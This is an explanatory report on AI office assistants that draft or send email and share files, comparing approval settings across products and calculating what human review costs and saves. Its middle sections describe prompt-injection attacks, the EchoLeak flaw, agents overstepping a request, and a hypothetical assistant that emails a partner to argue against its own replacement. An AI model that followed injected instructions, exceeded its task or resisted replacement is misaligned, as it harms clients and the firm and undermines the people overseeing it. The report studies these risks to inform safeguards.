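# AI assistants that draft while a person sends: what the approval step costs and protects in office work

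## What does it mean that the assistant drafts and a person sends?

AI assistants for office work are programs that read a person's email, calendar and files and use them to write new text. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Google's Gemini. By the autumn of 2026, at least some versions of each can also send email, but usually only after a person clicks to approve it. The approval step is the point at which a person must click before a message goes out or someone else gains access to a file.

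### One email, from arrival to reply

Suppose a client emails a project manager at a small architecture firm to ask whether the revised budget is ready and to request a copy. The manager has set her assistant to start work whenever this client writes. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes such a set-up, in which a new Gmail message can start a task and the task pauses when it reaches an action that needs approval. In other set-ups, she would open a chat and ask the assistant for a reply.

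The assistant reads the thread, including a message from last week in which the client asked for figures without tax. It searches the firm's Google Drive, finds two spreadsheets with similar names and picks the newer one. It writes a five-sentence reply with a link to the file. Only the firm's staff can open the spreadsheet, so the assistant also prepares a change to the sharing settings that would let the client view it. The assistant does not send the reply or change the settings until the manager clicks.

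She is in a meeting. At 11:40 she opens the reply, checks that the spreadsheet is the right one, softens the greeting and approves both actions. This takes her about ninety seconds.

Those ninety seconds are her working time, the minutes of attention a person spends on a task. The client has waited for more than an hour and a half, which is the elapsed time, measured from the start of the task to its end, waiting included. The two can differ greatly. If she had written the reply herself after the meeting, she might have spent ten minutes on it, and the client would have waited only a little longer.

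The assistant in this example is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Its tools come from connectors, which give it access to outside services such as Gmail or Google Drive. In practice, a connector is a list of narrow functions. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the directory entry for Claude's Gmail connector, listed 24 functions in early December 2026. Most search, label or tidy up mail. One creates a draft, and three send mail to someone else, as a new message, a reply or a forward. If a maker leaves those three off the list, the assistant cannot send mail through that connector.

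### Four arrangements

Makers put the approval step in different places, and some of their settings remove it. Current products use four arrangements, which differ in how much the assistant can do alone.

The most restrictive arrangement is draft-only access, in which the assistant can read and write drafts but cannot send or share anything. The manager would open the reply from her Drafts folder in Gmail, read it and press Send. She would then open the spreadsheet in Drive, press Share, enter the client's address and choose whether the client can edit or only view it. The assistant doesn't ask for permission in the chat because it couldn't send or share even with her approval. Copilot on a phone handles email this way. In an August 2026 notice, Microsoft (2026) described a draft that appears in Copilot Chat, which the person opens in Outlook Mobile to edit and send.

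Per-action approval lets the assistant send or share, but it must ask the person each time. The request appears in the chat, and its contents vary by product. In Manual mode, Claude's browser extension pauses before each action and offers two buttons, Allow and Deny, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. ChatGPT shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action, with a choice between Deny (or Decline) and Allow (or Allow once), according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Seeing the full message may take another click. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reviewer clicked Details to read the exact email, then clicked Allow, and the message arrived seconds later. Presumably the reviewer could have clicked Allow without opening Details. Google's preview card for Gemini, announced in *Create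 content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026), shows more and lets the person review, edit and confirm an email before it goes out.

Copilot Chat on a computer is a borderline case. It opens an editable draft with the message, subject and recipients, along with an Open button that moves the draft to Outlook and a Send button. ChatGPT added a similar Send button to its drafted emails in June 2026, according to Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web* (2026). Strictly speaking, the person sends the email here and the assistant never asks for approval. For the person, this differs little from approving each action, since she clicks once for each message and stays in the chat.

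In the next arrangement, an automated check (software, often a second AI model) allows or blocks actions in place of a person. The manager would usually see no approval request. The reply would go out, the client would get access to the spreadsheet, and she would learn of both afterwards from the chat or her Sent folder. The check stops the action or prompts her only when it detects a risk.

Anthropic calls its version Auto mode. In this mode, according to the late November 2026 text of *Use Google Workspace connectors*, sending and sharing can run without a request for approval unless the check flags the action as risky or the person's organisation requires approval. Anthropic adds that the check can miss risky actions. A person who wants to be asked again can switch to Manual or, where the option exists, set a single tool to "Always ask". The plainest account of the mechanism is in Anthropic's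 *Choose a permission mode*, written for the programming tool Claude Code, where a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user.

ChatGPT has a similar setting, "Allow low-risk actions", which lets it approve low-risk actions itself, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. OpenAI lists sending an email and changing sharing settings as examples of actions that can require additional review. So the manager's harmless reply to a client may well wait for a click in ChatGPT but go straight out in Claude's Auto mode, although both settings are meant to interrupt only for risk. OpenAI does not explain how it decides which actions are low-risk, and its wording ("can", "may") allows for exceptions.

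The loosest arrangement is standing permission, a setting that lets the assistant carry out a kind of action without asking each time. The person clicks once and after that sees only results. In ChatGPT the button is "Always allow". OpenAI offers it only for some personal accounts that the user has connected explicitly, and never to members of employer-managed workspaces. A saved approval does not override the product's other safety protections. Claude's browser extension has a setting called "Skip all approvals", in which Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic advises people to use it only when they completely trust everything involved in the task, a condition that is hard to meet with a mailbox that strangers can write to.

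A single assistant can work under several arrangements at once, because the arrangement depends on the kind of action. The manager's assistant read the thread and searched the Drive without asking her first. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* describes a similar division within Spark, an agent that works through longer jobs in the background. Spark can change a user's private to-do items in bulk without confirmation, but it asks before it edits a shared document or sends a message. The permission a person grants when she first connects an account doesn't determine whether the assistant will ask before each action. Anthropic notes that Google's sign-in screen mentions permission to send email, but whether Claude then asks her each time depends on settings in Claude.

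In Slack, the workplace chat service, Claude offers a person several arrangements in one prompt. When a colleague's request would use her own connectors, she can choose "Allow", "Allow with review", or decline. "Allow" starts the work in Auto mode, and Claude checks with her only before posting something that looks sensitive. "Allow with review" shows her every result before it reaches the channel. She can tick a checkbox to save her answer for future tasks. Until she does, the setting stays at "Ask every time".

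Most of this follows a pattern from January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by clicking and typing. Its system card described three tiers of restraint. Operator asked for confirmation before an action with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending an email. On sensitive sites, including email, it ran in a supervised "watch mode", which paused the work if the user left the page or went idle. It refused certain high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers. Watch mode takes more of the user's time, since they have to attend to the whole task and not only its last step. Gemini Spark keeps the confirmation and the refusal, but in its middle tier Google has the user take control of the browser to enter passwords and payment details.

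### Claude's Google connectors, July to November 2026

Anthropic moved through most of these arrangements with one product in about four months, and the dates show how quickly the line can shift.

In mid-July 2026, Claude could draft emails in Gmail but not send them. In *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude*, Dash (2026) listed the connector's tools, found none for sending, and called the integration "practically useless" for that purpose. The post appeared on the blog of Composio, which offers its own way to send Gmail from Claude, so the complaint also promotes Composio's alternative. But Fyxer, another vendor, described the same limit that month, and the tool list is easy to check.

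Claude could already send from Outlook by then. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date that ability to 7 July and list two requirements: an administrator of Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, had to consent to wider permissions, and an administrator had to enable the new tools for the organisation. For six weeks, the same assistant could send from one firm's mailbox but only draft in another's, so its ability to write a good email cannot explain the difference.

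The Gmail restriction ended on 18 August 2026, when Anthropic announced in a post on X that Claude could send email in Gmail and manage files in Google Drive. Users could control when Claude needed approval, and all paid plans had the feature, according to the post. traeai (2026) preserved the post with its date, and Android Authority (2026) reported it the next morning. Anthropic's own release notes have no entry for that day, so the exact date depends on those two sources. In *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, Schoon stressed that a reply could now go out without the user seeing it, but also noted that Claude asked for approval by default.

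In the version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* from the end of October, Claude still asks by default before sending, replying to or forwarding email in Gmail, and before sharing, moving or trashing files in Drive. On Team and Enterprise plans, which Anthropic sells to organisations, the account's owners decide whether members may let Claude take these actions without asking each time. The document does not mention auto mode.

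By late November, four weeks later, Anthropic had qualified the promise to say that Claude asks by default "outside Auto mode", and had added the passage on the automated check. The feature may have reached some users before the wording changed.

The number of people who still see an approval request for each email now depends on which mode they start in, and the connector page does not state the starting mode. Anthropic says Auto is the default in the Cowork side panel of the browser extension. Cowork is Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, and on 16 September Anthropic began to make everything it does available from any Claude conversation. Ordinary chats may now start in Auto mode too, but that is a guess. A careful user would check the menu before asking Claude to answer a client.

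Anthropic's pages also contradict each other. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's introduction to the Gmail connector still described it as read-only, unable to create, send or modify messages. That description is almost certainly out of date, since it conflicts with both the support text of late November and the directory entry of 3 December, which lists send, reply and forward tools. It is less clear which plans allow sending. The August announcement limited it to paid plans, but the newer support text offers the Google connectors to all users and does not separately specify who may send.

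### ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

ChatGPT's connected apps offer similar control through permission settings instead of modes. A user may see "Always ask", under which ChatGPT requests permission even to read; "Allow read actions"; "Allow low-risk actions", which applies unless another setting overrides it; and, for some individual apps or accounts, "Allow all actions". OpenAI warns that this last option carries elevated risk, and the standard selectors for a whole account or workspace do not offer it. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* lists file sharing among the actions that the Google Drive app can take, and administrators can switch off any action they do not want members to use.

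Microsoft began to roll out sending from Copilot Chat on 9 March 2026 to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme, according to its Outlook blog. Its later statements conflict on who has the feature. According to a notice that Microsoft (2026) updated on 7 July, it is on by default for licensed desktop users from early May, but at the end of July the support page still limited it to Frontier users. Microsoft lists sending on the user's behalf from shared and delegated mailboxes as not yet supported, which matters in offices where several people answer a common address or an assistant writes for a manager.

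With Gemini, the division between drafting and sending depends on where the person types. In late August 2026, Google said the ordinary chat could search and summarise mail, create calendar events and keep notes. Google did not list sending, and when the TechRadar reviewer asked Gemini to send an email, it replied that it could not. Two weeks later Google announced email sending, with a preview card, in its office apps for a range of business and paid consumer plans. Spark also asks first, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* lists emails alongside spending money as high-stakes actions. By late November, according to *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, Google was offering adults in six countries, including the United States and India, a free agent that can send email. Google promises on that page that Gemini works under the user's direction, but does not describe the approval click.

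| Product | Sending an email | Sharing a file | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Google Workspace connectors | Request each time by default outside Auto mode; in Auto mode, only if the check flags the message or the organisation requires approval | Same rule | Late November 2026 (Anthropic) |
| ChatGPT, connected apps | Approval card where the setting requires one; "Always allow" for some personal accounts | Possible through the Drive app; a change to sharing may need additional review | Late November 2026 (OpenAI; OpenAI) |
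| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Editable draft with a Send button; on phones the person sends from Outlook | Outside this email feature | July 2026 for computers (Microsoft); August 2026 for phones (Microsoft) |
| Gemini in Google's office apps | Preview card to review, edit and confirm | Not among the announced actions | 9 September 2026 (Google) |
| Gemini Spark | Confirmation before sending | Not among the listed Drive actions; edits to shared documents need confirmation | Late October 2026 (Google) |

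In this comparison, more assistants can handle sending an email than sharing a file. Claude and ChatGPT could prepare both the project manager's email and the client's access to the spreadsheet, then leave her to approve them. With Copilot Chat or Gemini, going by Microsoft's and Google's descriptions, she would approve the email and then open the spreadsheet and give the client access by hand. If she forgets, the client receives a link that does not open.

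## Why hold back sending and sharing in particular?

The project manager can fix a forgotten share in a minute, once the client writes back to ask for access to the spreadsheet. If the assistant shares the wrong spreadsheet with the client, she may not notice until the client has read it, and by then she can do little except apologise.

Four arguments support requiring approval before an assistant sends or shares something. Nobody can take back a message that someone has read. A mistake in it affects people who never chose to use the assistant. Its readers treat it as the user's own word, and it can carry private data out of the firm. The arguments differ in strength, and each would require approval for a slightly different set of actions.

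### Nobody can take back a sent message

A bad draft does no harm until it is sent. When Claude gained the ability to send from Gmail, Digital Trends pointed out that an incorrectly worded email is easy to fix as a draft but not after it is sent. Once the client's mail system has accepted the reply, the manager cannot change or delete the client's copy. A short delay before sending would give her a few seconds to change her mind, but it would not help after the client had read the message.

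Some mistakes in a sent email are easier to fix than others. A second email repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time, but if the first email revealed the fee that the firm quoted to the client's competitor, the client will still know the fee after an apology.

Anthropic applies a similar principle in its programming tool. According to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can edit files inside a project without a classifier checking the edits, and programmers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions. The classifier checks attempts to delete shared work or send internal data elsewhere. The principle also suits office work, where a draft is about as easy to discard as an edit.

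Irreversibility cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Claude also asks by default before it moves a file in Google Drive, and the user could move the file back.

### Other people bear the mistake

A bad draft wastes some of the manager's time, but once sent, it also wastes the client's time and may harm someone whose details appear in it. These people did not choose the assistant, cannot change its settings and may not know that it wrote the message. The manager's willingness to take a risk is therefore a poor guide to whether the risk is acceptable.

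This argument also applies to calendars. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reproduces Anthropic's list of what the Google connectors can do. The calendar entries include managing attendee lists and accepting or declining invitations, but unlike the entries for mail and files, they have no note that Claude asks first. Yet accepting an invitation tells the organiser something in the user's name, and an invitation reaches a client much as an email does. Perhaps Anthropic thinks a mistaken invitation does less harm, since anyone can cancel a meeting. That would be reasonable, but it means the case for requiring approval depends on the likely harm as well as on whether the action reaches another person.

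### The reader takes it as the user's word

A client who receives a price from the manager's address will assume she means to honor it, and a court may agree. A small Canadian case about a website chatbot suggests how the argument would go.

Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. The answer linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule. When Moffatt asked for a partial refund, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

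In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show that the other side owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

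Rivers also rejected the defence that Moffatt could have found the right rule by following the link, because customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. By the same reasoning, an architecture firm could not easily excuse a wrong price in an email by pointing to the right one in the attached spreadsheet.

The ruling has limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. The case concerned a misleading statement to a consumer, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a firm must honour a contract that an email assistant accepted without permission.

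The approval step gives the manager a chance to stop a bad promise before anyone relies on it. It doesn't move responsibility from her firm to the maker of the assistant, because the firm would probably have to answer for a misleading reply whether or not she had read it. Reading the message first is also an obvious way to take reasonable care, although Rivers did not discuss human review. This argument is strongest for emails that state a price, set a deadline or accept an offer, and there is little reason to interrupt her for a note that says "Thanks, received".

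### Private data can leave with the message

An assistant that can search a mailbox and a shared drive may put anything it finds there into an email, even if no attacker is involved. Slaughter and May's *Beyond cyber* (2025) describes AI tools that bring up documents their users should never have been able to see, usually because a colleague had misfiled them or given them the wrong security classification. The law firm blames the filing rather than the AI. Such a document stays inside the firm while the assistant can only draft, but one that can also send could email it to a client.

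The problem is worse when an attacker is involved. Prompt injection is text planted in an email, file or web page that an assistant mistakes for an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it reads as a single stream of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. An assistant may therefore treat an odd order in a stranger's email as part of its job, even though a person would know that the stranger wrote it.

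Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that the serious danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider can write, and a way to send data out. An assistant connected to a mailbox already has the first two, because the mailbox contains private data and anyone who knows the address can add to it. Letting the assistant send email gives it the third.

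The best argument for stopping at the Send button in particular is that removing an assistant's way to send data out limits its usefulness less than restricting what it can read. An office assistant is of little use if it can't read private mail, and a business mailbox generally has to accept messages from strangers. Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of the attacks he had collected on well-known products, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. Draft-only access closes one such route in advance, while per-action approval leaves it open but requires a person to approve each action.

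Willison doubts that better filters would make the approval click unnecessary. Some products claim to catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in web security, where attackers look for the remaining gap. Although he wrote this in June 2025 and models have changed since, his collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, which runs into 2026, still opens with a warning about the same combination.

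### Four causes of a harmful action

Anthropic sorts the causes of dangerous behavior an agent might show into four kinds. Its examples come from programming, where it keeps an internal log of incidents, but each cause has an equivalent in office work.

An agent shows overeager initiative when it understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would allow. In one incident, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program, and Claude also tried to delete copies on a shared server. In another, an agent prepared to post a faulty script on an outside website to get help with it, although the user might have considered the script confidential. Anthropic finds such behaviour tricky to catch because it looks like sensible problem-solving. In the architecture firm, the manager might ask for a reply about the budget, and the assistant might also email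 the structural engineer to chase a missing fee. An approval request would at least show the manager the email she had not asked for.

An honest mistake, in Anthropic's sense, is a misjudgement of how far an action's effects reach. A programming agent may mistake a system that other people depend on for a test system. An office assistant might send a frank note about costs to a mailing list that it thinks is internal but that includes the contractor. The manager can easily miss this mistake because the list's name looks right and the approval request may not show who is on it.

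In a prompt injection attack, a message from an unknown supplier might contain instructions for the assistant, which then drafts an email to the supplier with figures from another client's project. The manager would not recognize the address and would have no reason to send those figures, so she has a good chance of stopping the email if she reads it.

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Such an assistant might learn from a manager's mailbox that the firm plans to replace it with a rival product, then email the partner in charge, in the manager's name, to argue against the change. Anthropic wrote that it did not see such misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. It wrote this before Claude could send from Gmail, so the statement doesn't cover later models. The approval click would stop a crude attempt but would do much less against a model that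 wrote plausible emails and hid its purpose.

Anthropic blocks the action whichever of the four causes is behind it. Approval before sending has the same advantage, because the manager can refuse a strange email without knowing what caused it. Anthropic does not say how common each cause is, and a log from its own engineers would be a poor guide to office mail anyway. I can only guess, but similar names, old addresses and unclear mailing lists give an office assistant plenty of chances to make honest mistakes.

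### Sharing a file is different from sending it

When the manager attaches a spreadsheet to an email, the client gets a copy of that day's version. Sharing it through Google Drive gives the client access to the file itself, which she can withdraw later, so sharing is safer in that one respect. Slaughter and May advises firms to put links to access-controlled documents in their internal emails instead of attaching copies.

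Being able to withdraw access to a shared file gives the manager less control than it seems to. If the client has already downloaded the spreadsheet or copied the figures, withdrawing access does not remove those copies. Unlike an attachment, an open link also lets the client read every later version of the file until somebody removes the permission, even though the manager approved only one version. If she adds a column in March with notes on which clients pay late, a client who received access in January can read it.

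The problem is greater when the assistant shares a folder. If the client asks for "the budget files" and the assistant shares the folder that holds them, the client can usually open everything else in it, including anything colleagues add later. If the approval request names only the folder, the manager learns little about what she is sharing.

A file can also contain more than its sender realises. In 2022 the UK's Ministry of Defence disclosed a spreadsheet with sensitive details of more than 18,000 people connected with a relocation scheme for Afghans. According to GRC Solutions' *Human error and accidental data breaches*, the official who emailed it outside government believed it covered 150. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland published a spreadsheet that contained more personal data than it had meant to release, and the regulator fined it £750,000. Hammersmith and Fulham,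 a London council, published one with 35 hidden workbooks and left it online for over two years.

As far as Slaughter and May's account shows, no AI was involved in these cases. In each, someone had a good reason to share some information and released more than they intended. The same person could have clicked Allow on an assistant's request and still released the data, because neither the file's name nor its first page would have shown the problem. A more useful precaution, which Slaughter and May passes on from the regulator, is to convert a spreadsheet to a simpler format before release so that hidden data becomes visible.

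Sending and sharing therefore need different checks. Before an email goes out, the manager needs to read the text and check the recipients and any attachment. Before she shares a file, she also needs to know what else the file or folder contains, whether the client can edit it, and when the access should end. A wrong email often brings a puzzled reply within the hour, but a wrong permission may never prompt one, as the council's experience over two years suggests.

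### Transcripts that nobody chose to send

A well-known case of unwanted sharing by an office AI tool involves Otter, a service that records and transcribes meetings. *AI assistants are blabbing our embarrassing work secrets* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024) reports that after the engineer Alex Bilzerian had a Zoom meeting with venture capital investors, Otter emailed him a transcript that included what they said once he had left the call. They had discussed their firm's failures and "cooked metrics". The investors apologised, but he dropped the deal.

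The story rests on Bilzerian's word. He did not name the investors, and the main accounts include no version from any of them. Otter's reply, as the Inquirer quotes it, does not dispute what he said. Later retellings need some care. UC Today, for example, reports that the email arrived a few minutes after the call with several hours of the conversation that followed attached, which cannot be right.

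Other people described similar incidents. The software designer Isaac Naor told of a transcript that included remarks another participant had made about him while she was muted. *AI assistants are ratting you out for badmouthing your coworkers* (Lake, 2024) quotes a man who wrote that the same thing had happened to his wife at a grant meeting, where some people stayed on the call to talk privately and the tool kept recording and sent everything to everyone. Carleton College's *An uninvited guest* warns that Otter can keep joining meetings from a connected calendar after a user has stopped using it, and that participants may then get summaries by email. Staff there believed the faculty member who reported this but could not reproduce the exact outcome.

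These cases are weak evidence about an AI agent's judgement, because Otter was only following a sharing setting when it shared the investors' conversation with Bilzerian. They better illustrate the risk of standing permission. Someone who allows a tool to share every transcript is thinking of ordinary meetings, and cannot foresee the one in which a guest leaves early and the hosts keep talking.

Otter replied that users can change or stop sharing at any time, but doing so could not help the investors once Bilzerian had read the email. Hatim Rahman, who studies AI and work at Northwestern University, proposed a better remedy in the Inquirer's article. If some people leave a meeting halfway through, the tool could prompt the organiser to decide whether they should still get the full transcript. The organiser could do this without reading hours of text. Zoom avoids some of the risk by sending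 its meeting summaries only to the host by default.

### People misdirect email too

An assistant's mistakes should be compared with those people already make. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), collects reports of personal data breaches. Its *Incident types* includes a category for personal data emailed to the wrong recipient.

Misdirected email was the most common type of incident in the last three months of 2024, at 21% of reports, according to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025). Beyond Encryption, a company that sells email security, puts the ICO's count for the whole of 2023 at 1,744, or 16% of the total. The number has probably grown. The ICO's *Performance overview* lists 12,412 reported breaches of all kinds in the year to March 2025 and 17,431 in the following year. If the 21% share held throughout the earlier year,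 organisations reported about 2,600 misdirected emails, or 50 a week. In Guernsey, which has a separate regulator, misdirected email was again the most common type of breach in the first quarter of 2026, according to ODPA's *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*.

These figures cover only reported accidents, and the true number must be higher. They exclude an email that sends a confidential design to a rival unless it also contains personal data, and some senders never notice their mistake. The ICO also does not know how many emails people sent correctly, so its figures cannot be used to calculate an error rate to compare with an assistant's.

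These incidents do bear on how much to expect from an approval click. In most of them, a person presumably had the address on the screen and pressed Send anyway. Osterman Research blames autocomplete in address fields and the frenetic pace of office work. An assistant that replies within an existing thread can avoid autocomplete errors by taking the address from the thread. When it starts a new message and has to choose between two people with the same first name, it may do no better than a hurried employee. The manager then has to spot the wrong name in an approval request, and people who miss wrong names in their own emails will miss some in the assistant's.

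### What the approval step does not stop

The approval step protects only against harm from actions that need approval. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, could let data leak while the assistant was only reading. In such a case the manager has no email to refuse, so the maker has to fix the software.

A bad summary doesn't go through the approval step either. Suppose the manager asks what the client wanted, and the assistant leaves out the request for figures without tax. She then quotes the client the wrong total over the phone, even though the assistant has sent and shared nothing. She could have caught the error only by going back to the original thread, which she had asked for a summary to avoid.

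Finally, she may approve a draft that is wrong. An invented delivery date in a fluent paragraph is harder to notice than a clumsy greeting, unless she already knows the real date or looks it up. The approval request gives her a chance to check, but whether she does depends partly on how many other requests she has clicked through that morning.

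## How can the cost of the approval step be calculated?

The approval step takes a little of the project manager's time on every message and occasionally saves her a great deal of trouble. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how long she needs to check a draft, how often a draft would do harm if sent, and how likely she is to notice the problem. Simple arithmetic can combine these three quantities, and the results vary widely between emails.

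### Two emails

Suppose the manager needs C minutes to write an email unaided. With an assistant, she spends P minutes on the instruction and R minutes reading the draft. A share q of drafts need editing, which takes E minutes each time, so editing costs her qE minutes on average. K is the time for the click and the change of window. With the approval step, she saves

C − (P + R + qE + K)

minutes per message. If the assistant sends without asking, she saves C − P, less the expected cost of bad messages. The table leaves that cost aside for now and compares her reply about the budget with a one-line acknowledgement. All the inputs are assumptions, with times in minutes.

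| | Budget reply | Acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| C, writing unaided | 4 | 0.5 |
| P, instructing the assistant | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| R, reading the draft | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| q, chance that the draft needs editing | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E, editing time when it does | 1 | 0.3 |
| K, click and change of window | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Saved with the approval step | 2.85 | 0.12 |
| Saved without it, before the cost of bad messages | 3.75 | 0.40 |
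| Share of the saving that survives | 76% | 30% |

The approval step takes 0.9 minutes for the budget reply and 0.28 minutes, or about 17 seconds, for the acknowledgement. The acknowledgement is quicker to approve, but the assistant could save her only 24 seconds on it before approval time is subtracted. If she hesitates for another seven seconds, she saves no time compared with typing "Thanks, received" herself.

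*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) provides a rough check on C. In this laboratory experiment, 48 people answered batches of 12 simple emails using a fact sheet. When they weren't interrupted, they took about 23 minutes per batch, or 1.9 minutes for a reply of about 31 words. Four minutes is therefore believable for a longer reply that involves finding a spreadsheet.

Even if no draft needed editing, she would keep only 84% of the saving on the budget reply and 38% on the acknowledgement, because she would still have to read each draft and click to send it.

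The same limit applies to much larger jobs. *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, estimates the time for a job as the model's working time, plus an expert's review time, plus the chance of a failed draft multiplied by the time to do the job by hand. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses GDPval's figures to calculate the best possible case. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. Even with an instant and flawless model, the work could go at most 3.7 times faster unless review got quicker. GPT-5's drafts beat the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert had to redo all the others from scratch, the average would be about 360 minutes, only slightly less than doing every task by hand.

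Ordinary emails take far less than seven hours, but the ratio of checking time to writing time matters for them too. It is 27% in GDPval, 30% for the acknowledgement and only 12.5% for the budget reply. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, bases the economic case on this ratio. A tool that copies fields out of documents can save money even if someone checks everything, but in work that depends on judgement, checking may take nearly as long as deciding. Some emails require that kind of judgement. If a client asks whether a delay entitles her to a refund, the manager has to read the contract and work out the answer again before approving the draft, so R is nearly as large as C.

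### When the step pays for itself

To count the benefit, let e be the share of drafts that would do harm if sent, L the average cost of each in minutes, and d the share of them that the manager catches. Without the approval step, bad messages cost e × L minutes per message on average. With it, the ones she misses still cost (1 − d) × e × L. The difference is what the step saves, so it pays when

d × e × L > R + qE + K

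If she catches half of the bad messages and each would waste an hour, d × L is 30 minutes. The step then saves time overall on the budget reply if more than 3% of drafts are bad (0.9 ÷ 30), and on the acknowledgement if more than about 0.9% are (0.28 ÷ 30). A bad acknowledgement is probably much rarer than a bad budget reply, and quicker to put right, which may be why few people would bother to check one despite the lower threshold. The table below shows how much the thresholds vary.

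| Share caught, d | Cost of a bad message, L | Threshold for the budget reply | Threshold for the acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 3% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 hour | 15% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 100 hours | 0.03% | 0.009% |
| 0.1 | 100 hours | 0.15% | 0.05% |

If she catches only one bad message in ten, 15% of budget replies would have to be bad before checking them saved more time than it took, and most people would stop using an assistant with that error rate. When a bad message puts 100 hours at stake, her review is still worthwhile if one draft in 700 is bad. If she catches none (d = 0), the step only wastes time, whatever the stakes.

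The condition slightly undervalues the approval step because it counts all editing time against the step, although some edits improve an email that would have done no harm. If those edits are worth the time they take, qE drops out of the condition and the threshold for the budget reply falls from 3% to 2%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a more general version of this condition for software that reads figures from documents. Review is worthwhile when the chance that a figure is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance of an error remaining after review and c is the cost of the review. With r equal to (1 − d) × e and c equal to R + qE + K, this becomes the condition above. The general version also allows for errors the reviewer introduces, such as when a manager changes a correct total, because r can include them. It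 also implies that some mistakes are never worth checking for. With d at 0.5, the manager should not check acknowledgements at all if a bad one takes less than 34 seconds to fix.

L is an average, so it can mislead. Suppose that 99 out of 100 bad messages waste ten minutes each and the last wastes 5,000. The average is about an hour. If the manager catches 60% of the ordinary mistakes but misses the serious one, such as a spreadsheet with hidden data, her d is 0.59, and the formula gives a saving of nearly 36 minutes per bad message. She actually saves about six, because most of the wasted time comes from the message she missed.

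She could read more carefully, which raises both d and R. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who review AI drafts, each extra minute of review removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk. If half a minute catches half of the mistakes, a full minute catches three quarters, so the second half-minute catches half as many as the first. With L at 60, that second half-minute is worthwhile only if more than 3.3% of drafts are bad. In real mail the returns may fall faster, since rereading a draft won't expose an invented delivery date.

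Some harms also resist conversion into minutes. Saving the manager four minutes per email does not compensate a client whose medical details leak, however many emails the assistant sends. *Evolving with AI*

A 2026 study of programmers suggests that people can misjudge even everyday costs. Of those surveyed, 53% reported no change in how often they switched context with AI tools, but activity logs showed a slight rise among AI users. The framework in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) weighs the benefits of an assistant's action against interruption, mistakes and loss of privacy, but no benefit can justify an action that the user has not authorised.

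### Act, ask or do nothing

The break-even condition applies to a whole class of messages, but an assistant could instead decide message by message and ask only when it is unsure. Eric Horvitz worked out a rule for this at Microsoft and applied it to email in a system called LookOut (*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, 1999).

LookOut ran on top of Outlook and helped with scheduling. When the user opened an email, a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her whether to act, or acted without asking. When it acted, it found the date and time in the text and opened a filled-in appointment, which she could correct and save. If the email gave no definite time, it showed her the most relevant day, week or month.

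The rule starts from four outcomes, since the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Let p be the probability that she wants the action. The expected utility of acting is

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and that of doing nothing is

p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

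Write B for the benefit of acting when she wants it, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), and H for the harm of acting when she doesn't, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). The two options are equally good at the probability p* where p* × B = (1 − p*) × H, which gives

p* = H ÷ (B + H)

The system should act when p is above the threshold p*. The threshold is 50% if harm and benefit are equal, and 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit.

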